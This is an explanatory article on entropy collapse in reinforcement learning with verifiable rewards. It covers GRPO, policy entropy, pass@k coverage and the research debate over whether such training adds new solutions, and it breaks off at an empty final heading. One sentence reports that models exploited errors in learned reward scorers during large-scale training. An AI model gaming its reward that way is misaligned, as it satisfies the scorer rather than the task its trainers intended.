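# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for reasoning models

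## How reasoning models are trained on checkable answers, and how variety is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. Much of the progress in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, comes from this method.

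Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises the share of problems that a model solves on a single try, but it also tends to make the model's answers more alike. Early in training, the model's uncertainty about its next word often drops quickly towards zero, which is called entropy collapse. Researchers disagree about what harm this does, and about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that it previously could not solve at all.

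### One step of training

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly released family of models. It kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but replaced the learned scoring model with a function that gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described applying this kind of training directly to a base model (the model before reinforcement learning), with no human-written solutions to imitate first. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

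In each training step of DeepSeek's recipe, the model writes 16 complete answers, or rollouts, to each of 32 questions. For a mathematics question, the model must put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a rule can compare it with the known answer. For code, a compiler runs the program against test cases. A second reward covers formatting, but nothing checks whether the reasoning that leads to the answer is sound.

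The trainer then has to decide how good each reward is by the standard of what the model usually manages on that problem. This quantity is the advantage. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the model's own size to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem:

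advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(1 × 7)/8, or about 0.331. The correct rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65. Each of the seven wrong ones gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. The scale of the rewards cancels in the division, so rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one give the same advantages. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses +1 and −1.

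What remains is to change the model's weights. In the language of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) and so, token by token, over whole answers. The update follows the policy gradient, which for one rollout is

Σₜ advantage × ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the problem, yₜ the token at position t and π the policy. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely in their context, and a negative one makes them less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, whatever the favoured tokens gain, their alternatives lose. Under GRPO with a single reward at the end, every token of an answer carries the same advantage. A pointless detour inside a correct solution therefore gets the same push as the step that cracked the problem, and a sound opening to a wrong solution gets pushed down. Most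 implementations also clip the update, which removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than about 20% in the favoured direction in one round, and some add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with k correct rollouts out of G, the update has the factor √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, multiplied by the contrast between the group's correct and wrong answers. For eight rollouts, that factor is 0.33 with one correct, 0.5 with four correct, and 0 with none or all correct.

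Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%, partly because the model solved 11.2% of the problems in either all or none of its recorded attempts. To avoid empty updates, *DAPO* keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, but this also means that problems the model never gets right drop out of training.

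### Exploration and policy entropy

RLVR in this standard form trains on the model's own output, so it can't reward a solution that the model never writes. All reinforcement learning involves some version of this trade-off between exploitation (reusing what has worked) and exploration (trying what might work better). A language model explores by sampling randomly from its next-token probabilities. When those probabilities concentrate on very few tokens, the eight rollouts come out nearly identical, as *DAPO* reports for some problems in its first runs. Near-identical rollouts tend to be all right or all wrong, and then learning on that problem stops. This is harmless if the model has mastered the problem, but it can leave the model stuck on a problem it keeps getting wrong.

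Policy entropy measures how much randomness is left. At a single position in an answer it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.386, or about 1.04 nats. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is only about 0.11 nats. Taking the exponential turns these figures into an effective number of equally likely options: 2.8 in the first case, 1.1 in the second.

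For a whole model, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, average this quantity over every position t of the sampled answers y to the problems x in a training set D:

H(π, D) = −(1/|D|) Σₓ (1/|y|) Σₜ E[log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)]

The trainer can compute average entropy for each batch during training, so it is a convenient warning sign, but a coarse one. A model that is uncertain only about wording can have the same average entropy as one that is uncertain about which theorem to apply, and only the second is exploring in a way that matters for mathematics.

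### Pass@k and coverage

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each try, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

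pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all its problems. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. How quickly the score rises with k depends heavily on the hardest problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that if success probabilities follow a power law near zero, the unsolved share shrinks slowly, as a power of k, so the score can keep rising through hundreds of attempts.

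In practice p is unknown. The 2021 Codex paper therefore has the evaluator draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one. With 200 samples, one of them correct, and k = 100, the estimate is 0.5, because the lone success falls into half of all possible selections. Putting the measured rate of 1/200 into the simpler formula would give 0.39. Over repeated experiments that shortcut comes out too low on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased.

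Pass@k at a large k, often 128, 256 or 1,024, measures a model's coverage, the set of problems it can solve within k tries. Lucky guesses can inflate it, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out for mathematics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

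Pass@k scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. For one model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which helps when any of a hundred can be correct but hurts when only one counts. Comparing two models at the same temperature may therefore favor one of them.

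Two models' pass@k curves can cross, and much of the dispute over RLVR is about such crossings. For example, on a benchmark of two problems, a base model might solve each with probability 0.05 per try. After training, the model might solve the first with probability 0.9 per try but never solve the second.

| Tries per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
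| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

On a single try, the trained model is nine times as accurate as the base model. From the fourteenth try onwards, the base model is ahead, and by the hundredth it has almost certainly solved both problems, while the trained model has still solved only one.

GRPO could produce this result even if the checker works correctly. At a success rate of 0.05, all eight rollouts in a group are wrong about two-thirds of the time. Suppose the first problem happens to yield a few correct answers early on. The updates then favour whatever those answers have in common, and they change the same weights the model uses for the second problem. This may make correct solutions to the second problem even rarer, and a group with only wrong answers provides no training signal to counteract that.

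Entropy can fall without coverage falling. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, write p as the total probability of all the correct answers to a problem. If a model used to reach the right result by five routes and now always takes one of them, it has lost entropy, but its p and pass@k may have risen. In the two-problem example, the loss of coverage comes entirely from the second problem, where p has fallen to zero. Low entropy makes such a loss harder to repair because the model no longer samples the answers that could reverse it.

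### Narrowing under a correctness check

Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues found that training on human preferences also narrows a model's output. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes RLVR as replacing these pairwise preferences with rewards that a program can check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, writes that preference tuning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgment. DeepSeek used both kinds of reward for R1. It trained a helpfulness scorer on 66,000 preference pairs but did not use learned scorers for the reasoning tasks, because it had observed that models could exploit the scorers' errors during large-scale training.

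Under RLHF, the reward model can score one acceptable answer above another, so some of the loss of variety may reflect what the raters wanted. A pure correctness check gives every correct solution the same reward, however unusual its method. If one method still displaces the others, the cause must be how the model samples and how the algorithm updates it. This loss may also do measurable harm, since a model that stops using a method can stop solving some problems.

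*DeepSeekMath* reported a similar result before the term RLVR was in use. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among K answers but left pass@K unchanged. The paper suggested that training may have made correct answers more likely without improving the model's underlying ability. This is limited evidence about RLVR, because the run used a learned reward model and covered only one 7-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks.

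The later debate has produced three main views. Cui and colleagues argue that accuracy rises as entropy is used up, so it stops improving when entropy runs out, unless the trainer controls entropy. Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more likely and adds no new ones. Chen and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on overtraining that RLVR can reach new solutions if its updates come from problems the model has not yet solved.

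## First view: accuracy rises as entropy is used up, so entropy must be controlled

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They did nothing to maintain entropy, and in every run it fell steeply at first and then continued towards zero, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so accuracy improved little over the remaining two-thirds of training.

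### A curve with a ceiling

Accuracy and entropy moved together so closely that two coefficients were enough to link them:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here R is validation accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. The term exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, and accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. The number can't go below one, its value at zero entropy, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. For example, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the formula gives an accuracy of 24% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 46% at 0.1 nats, and a maximum of 50% at zero entropy.

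Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve changed with the training data, but not when GRPO was replaced with two other algorithms. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the curve's two coefficients changed smoothly with model size.

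A close fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both quantities change quickly early in training and slowly later, and a smooth curve with two free coefficients will fit many pairs of quantities that do this. The forecast is a harder test, but it covers only runs in which nobody intervenes. Cui and colleagues say the law may not be universal, because entropy patterns differed in projects that used other starting models or training data from outside the model. Support for the causal claim has to come from the mechanism and from experiments that deliberately change entropy.

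### Why entropy falls

A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function: π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), where z_a is the logit of token a and the sum runs over all tokens b. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one logit gives

∂H/∂z_a = −π(a) · (log π(a) + H)

The average of log π is −H, so the bracket is the amount by which the token's log-probability exceeds the average. Raising the logit of a likely token therefore lowers entropy, and raising the logit of an unlikely one increases it. Adding up the effects of small changes Δz in all the logits gives

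ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise tend to belong to tokens that were already likely. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the output, every logit changes by the step size η times the advantage A. Hence

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A)

Take a problem with two possible answers, treat each answer as a single choice, and let the model give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the advantage is the reward minus its mean (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). If the likely answer is right, the mean reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. They average zero, which makes the covariance simply the average product of log-probability and advantage:

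0.9 × (−0.105) × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−2.303) × (−0.9) ≈ +0.20

If the rare answer is right, every advantage changes sign and the covariance is −0.20.

| | Likely answer is right | Rare answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the likely answer | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage of the rare answer | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Covariance | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Entropy before the update (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Entropy after a step of size 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.345 |

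The ordinary policy gradient multiplies each logit change by the token's own probability. In this example, the covariances keep their signs but shrink to less than a fifth of their size, becoming +0.036 and −0.036.

Entropy falls because a reasonably good model is usually right about the answers it already favours. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. It stayed positive throughout and tracked the fall in entropy. It was highest early in training, and higher for easy problems than for hard ones.

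The derivation assumes that the step is small and that the policy is a "tabular softmax", in which each token in each context has its own logit that training can change without affecting any other. Real models violate the second assumption because all their predictions share the same weights, but the formula still predicts entropy changes well. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared its predictions with the measured entropy at successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. The formula gave the correct direction of change in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change.

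Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, dropped the tabular assumption. They proved that for small steps, rollouts with a positive advantage lower entropy and those with a negative advantage raise it, provided the model gives the rollout a high enough probability. Both effects are stronger for more probable rollouts. The model gives its correct rollouts higher probabilities than its wrong ones, so entropy falls on balance even though GRPO's advantages average zero.

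### Remedies that act on a few tokens

The classic remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that favours uncertainty. Cui and colleagues found it very sensitive to its weight. At 0.001 or below it hardly changed the entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, attribute such failures to the bonus raising entropy indiscriminately, regardless of reward. It can therefore make the model less sure of routine steps as well as real choices, and it can outweigh the advantage terms. In their own run with a bonus, entropy and answer length surged after about 400 steps.

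Cui and colleagues also tried the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Entropy stayed stable, but accuracy got worse. A likely reason is that the penalty resists useful changes along with harmful ones. *DAPO* leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. ProRL, a longer training run from 2025, kept the penalty but periodically reset the reference copy. According to *STARE* (2026), sampling at a higher temperature during training only delays the collapse.

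More targeted methods treat particular tokens differently. *DAPO* introduced the oldest of these, clip-higher, because ordinary clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. The usual 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in one round, but it doesn't restrict a token at 0.9, whose limit of 1.08 is above the maximum possible probability. Clip-higher raises the upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%, because loosening the lower limit would let training push rare tokens down to zero.

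Xu and colleagues later found that the upper limit mostly blocked updates that would have raised entropy, while the lower limit mostly blocked updates that would have reduced it, which explains why loosening only the upper limit helps. In *DAPO*'s experiments, adding clip-higher raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, a small part of the full recipe's rise from 30% to 50%.

Cui and colleagues instead choose tokens by covariance. For each token in a batch they multiply two numbers: its log-probability minus the batch average, and its advantage minus the batch average. The results are extremely uneven. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B the mean over all tokens was 0.003, but over the top 0.02% it was 5.65. They proposed two ways of restraining these outliers:

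- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with very high covariance, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update.
- KL-Cov ranks the tokens and applies a KL penalty to the highest 0.2% (0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model). The penalty measures movement from the policy that wrote the rollouts, so it slows these tokens down without tying them to the original model.

With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in the GRPO run after GRPO's entropy had flattened out. These are the average scores that Cui and colleagues report over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

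| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| 32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

The gains at 32B are substantial, but the baseline looks weak. Plain GRPO scored 21.8% on AIME 2024 with the 32B model, barely above its 21.2% with the 7B model. *DAPO*'s plain GRPO run started from the same 32B base model and reached 30%, in a setup that allowed longer answers. The ranking of the two new methods at 7B is also uncertain, because a simple mean of the seven benchmark scores reverses it, with 41.7 for Clip-Cov and 41.1 for KL-Cov.

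### Higher entropy without wider coverage

Cui and colleagues found no relation between the entropy level a trainer imposes and the resulting accuracy, though there should be one if accuracy depended on how much entropy remained. They leave open whether an optimal level exists. Their successful interventions also show a limit of the law. KL-Cov reached higher accuracy at higher entropy, so b − a is the ceiling for an uncontrolled run and can't be a fixed limit of the model.

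Their results table reports average accuracy but not pass@k at large k, so it can't show whether the extra entropy let the models solve a wider range of problems. Xu and colleagues measured both on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also tested a version of GRPO that makes one update per batch of rollouts instead of the usual eight.

| Method | Average accuracy, six benchmarks (%) | Pass@64, AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
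| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Clip-higher | 49.8 | 63.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 68.4 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. By that measure, clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are level with plain GRPO in coverage, and the entropy bonus covers about three fewer problems. The one-update version of GRPO fits the first view even less well. Its entropy collapsed as fast as the usual version's, from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps, yet it matched the accuracy of the methods that control entropy. Most of those methods' gain over plain GRPO may therefore have been achievable without controlling entropy.

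OPEFO, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, did best on both measures, though its lead over one-update GRPO in pass@64 was less than one problem. For each batch, it estimates the total amounts by which token updates would raise and lower entropy, then rescales both groups of updates until the totals are equal. If the lowering updates total 3 units and the raising ones total 1, it multiplies the lowering updates by 0.5 and the raising ones by 1.5, so that each group totals 1.5.

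Raising the sampling temperature doesn't restore coverage either. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still had lower coverage than the base model at large k.

### Training a model to be more certain

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to be as certain as possible improved their reasoning. Such training should do harm if a model needs its entropy in order to improve. One of the paper's methods rewards only low entropy and never checks the answers. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics and another 7B model for programming, it did about as well on most tasks as GRPO trained with correct answers, and better on a few.

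Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gains to capable models being right more often when they are confident. This is the case in the left-hand column of the two-answer example, where a correctness check and a preference for certainty push in the same direction. The method should work less well where confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Consistent with this, gains in mathematics were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, and a task about individual people's values showed no gains. They also used validation scores to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run, so their results would not show any damage from longer training.

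Other work also finds that lowering entropy can raise accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families and sizes, although some of the largest came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports gains from training on a single unlabelled example for about ten gradient steps. One of the models that improved was a 7B model pretrained from scratch on data cleared of benchmark problems, so memorized test questions can't explain its improvement.

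These results support one half of the first view, that accuracy on a single try can come from reducing entropy. Cui and colleagues accept that this is safe early in training, while the model's confidence is well founded. A fall in entropy is therefore not evidence of damage in itself. Whether it does harm depends on how fast entropy falls and what kind of variety the model loses.

### Which uncertainty disappears

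The best evidence on speed comes from Li and colleagues, whose method, Entrocraft, keeps entropy close to a chosen curve by leaving some rollouts out of the update. It discards rollouts with a positive advantage when entropy is below the target range, and rollouts with a negative advantage when entropy is above it. Holding entropy at a fixed target of 0.5 worked for about 200,000 training samples and then became unstable, because the improving model produced too few wrong answers to push entropy back up. A steady decline from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked best.

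After 400,000 samples, this schedule scored 16.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.0% for Clip-Cov, 13.6% for clip-higher and 9.4% for plain GRPO. GRPO had stopped improving after the first 100,000 samples. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, Clip-Cov fell from 79.7% to 77.5% over the last 100,000 samples as the model's entropy rose sharply. In a shorter comparison on 30 AIME problems, Entrocraft solved 14 within 32 tries and GRPO solved 12, which is weak evidence that Entrocraft can solve a wider range of problems.

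Yu and colleagues argue that average entropy is the wrong quantity to control, because it mixes uncertainty in correct answers with uncertainty in failed ones. If p is the share of correct answers, then

average token entropy = p × entropy on correct answers + (1 − p) × entropy on failed answers

Suppose the entropy is 0.2 nats on correct answers and 0.4 on failed ones. If training raises the share of correct answers, p, from 0.3 to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the average entropy falls by almost a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26, although neither kind of answer has become less varied. Failed answers do tend to have higher entropy. Yu and colleagues found this in all 12 of their trained models, and it held when they compared correct and failed answers to the same questions, though in two models the difference was within the margin of error.

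Entropy on correct answers still mixes variety of wording with variety of method. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues grouped correct, soundly reasoned answers by their mathematical strategy and computed the effective number of strategies before and after training. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 the results were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
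| Base model | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO, a method that restrains entropy-raising updates from wrong answers, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still nearly matched GRPO's accuracy, but its pass@64 and range of strategies suffered. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training than most of the other methods, but had the lowest accuracy of the trained models in the table. Clip-Cov is missing from the table because its 7B run broke down. By step 4,000, its answers were reaching the length limit without a final result, and its accuracy was 0.2%.

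Trained models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64. This pattern comes from five models at 7B and six at 3B, all from one family and each trained once. A language model judged whether the reasoning was sound. At 7B, no trained model with a reported pass@64 beat the base model, and only EP-GRPO, which weights advantages by token entropy, matched it. At 3B, four of the six beat the base model's 92.8%, by at most 0.8 points.

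## Second view: training makes the base model's own solutions more likely and adds no new ones

The 7B base model's strong performance at 64 tries fits a pattern that Yue and colleagues reported in April 2025, in a paper they revised that November. Their study was much larger and compared models before and after RLVR in three domains.

| Domain | Models before RLVR | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
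| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. A top-p setting of 0.95 limited sampling to the smallest set of tokens covering 95% of the probability.

The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up and overtook them in all three domains as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained counterpart at 128 tries. On AIME 2024, base models also overtook Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two public models known for strong results on that test, after starting nearly 30 points behind.

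The success rates on individual Minerva problems show how this happens. After training, the 7B model solved more problems nearly every time and fewer problems 10% or 20% of the time, but there were also more problems that it never solved.

### One run followed over time

Most of these trained models came from other groups, with different data and settings. Yue and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 problems from the olympiad collection Omni-MATH, and kept 821 others for testing. The results in percent were:

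| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the loss in test coverage came between steps 150 and 450, when coverage fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Over the same steps, single-try accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times by step 450, which fits the overtraining explanation that Chen and colleagues propose.

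Early in training, coverage hardly fell. The same paper compares six algorithms, using GRPO's scores from step 150. On the test problems at 256 tries, Reinforce++ scored 69.7% and PPO and RLOO 69.2%, against the base model's 69.1%. On MATH-500, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. These margins are only a few problems, so they don't show that coverage grew, but they contradict the paper's statement that base models consistently outperform the trained ones at large k.

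With all six algorithms, single-try accuracy on the test problems was at least 41 points below what the base model reached in 256 tries. RLOO had the best single-try accuracy, 28.1%. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight improved coverage slightly, but not to the base model's level. A small KL penalty left single-try accuracy about the same and reduced coverage considerably.

### Whether the solutions were already there

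A trained model could solve fewer problems in total and still solve some that the base model could not. Yue and colleagues therefore listed which AIME 2024 problems Qwen2.5-7B solved at least once before and after training. The base model solved 23 of the 30, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

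Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text's tokens. For two AIME problems, the base model and the trained model each generated 16 answers. Under the base model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's more typical answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's output.

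Perplexity is weak evidence for that conclusion because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on three steps, each with a probability of 0.001 under the base model. The base model would write this solution at most once in a billion tries, yet the three steps raise the solution's perplexity by only about 2%.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the stronger model's reasoning, stayed well above the base model at every k tested. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made a closer comparison by training the same base model on one dataset, once to imitate written solutions and once with *DAPO*'s reinforcement learning method. At 256 tries on OlympiadBench, imitation raised coverage from 78.2% to 81.8%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 72.9%. On AIME 2025, imitation raised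 coverage from 15 problems to 19, and reinforcement learning raised it to 17.

A 7B model can therefore learn to solve more problems, so its size isn't what limits RLVR. The contrast doesn't show that reinforcement learning never produces new reasoning, since much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in the first comparison, comes from RLVR.

### Restoring entropy after training

Lost entropy seems to explain only part of the lost coverage. In their temperature test on AMC 2023, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy, which increased the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. Its coverage rose slightly but stayed below the base model's.

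Temperature can't undo a change in which steps the model prefers. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so the order of the options stays the same. Suppose a solution depends on choosing the less likely of two steps, and training has cut that step's probability from 0.2 to 0.001. At a temperature of 0.6, the base model takes the step about 9% of the time. At 0.9, the trained model would take it about 0.05% of the time, and the top-p cut-off reduces that to zero.

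The test adds entropy only after training, so it does not rule out Cui and colleagues' reply that the ceiling comes from letting entropy collapse during training, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### What a model never samples

Wu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives a correct solution a probability of exactly zero, RLVR leaves it at zero, because training can't reward a solution that the model never writes.

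Real language models don't meet this condition, because the softmax function gives every token a nonzero probability. Wu and colleagues therefore count a solution as reachable only if its probability exceeds a threshold. If a correct answer hasn't appeared in k tries, its probability is below about 3/k with 95% confidence, since (1 − 3/k)ᵏ is roughly 0.05. For 8,192 tries, the limit is 0.037%.

Their argument that solutions below the threshold stay below it is much weaker. It allows a solution's probability to grow by a factor of up to exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the solution's length in tokens and K the number of updates. For 5,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of one millionth, that factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a probability of 0.01% to near certainty. The proof also leaves out updates from other problems, which change the same weights and could make an unsampled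 solution more likely. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether RLVR reaches rare solutions.

Wu and colleagues counted the problems that public models gained or lost the ability to solve through RLVR, using 1,024 to 8,192 tries per problem. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, language and factual questions.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
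|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Two equally capable models would also differ on some problems by chance, but gains and losses would roughly balance. The first four models lost clearly more problems than they gained, while chance could explain the difference for the fifth. The narrowing was small, since all five could still solve at least 93% of the problems they could solve before training. Gains were clearer on a few puzzle tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to better answer formatting and to combining steps the base model could already do separately.

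They also found that uncertainty about the next token can rise while final answers become more alike. They sampled 32 responses to each problem and computed the entropy of the final answers, which is zero if all 32 agree. With DAPO-32B, average token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 nats, but answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. ProRL-1.5B followed the same pattern, while both entropies fell for the AceReason and Skywork models.

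Part of the fall in answer entropy reflects higher accuracy, because these mathematics problems usually have one right answer. If a model spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, raising its accuracy from 40% to 60% lowers answer entropy from 2.05 to 1.59 nats, even though the errors are as varied as before. The finding still confirms that high token entropy does not guarantee varied answers.

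### How training can lose rare solutions

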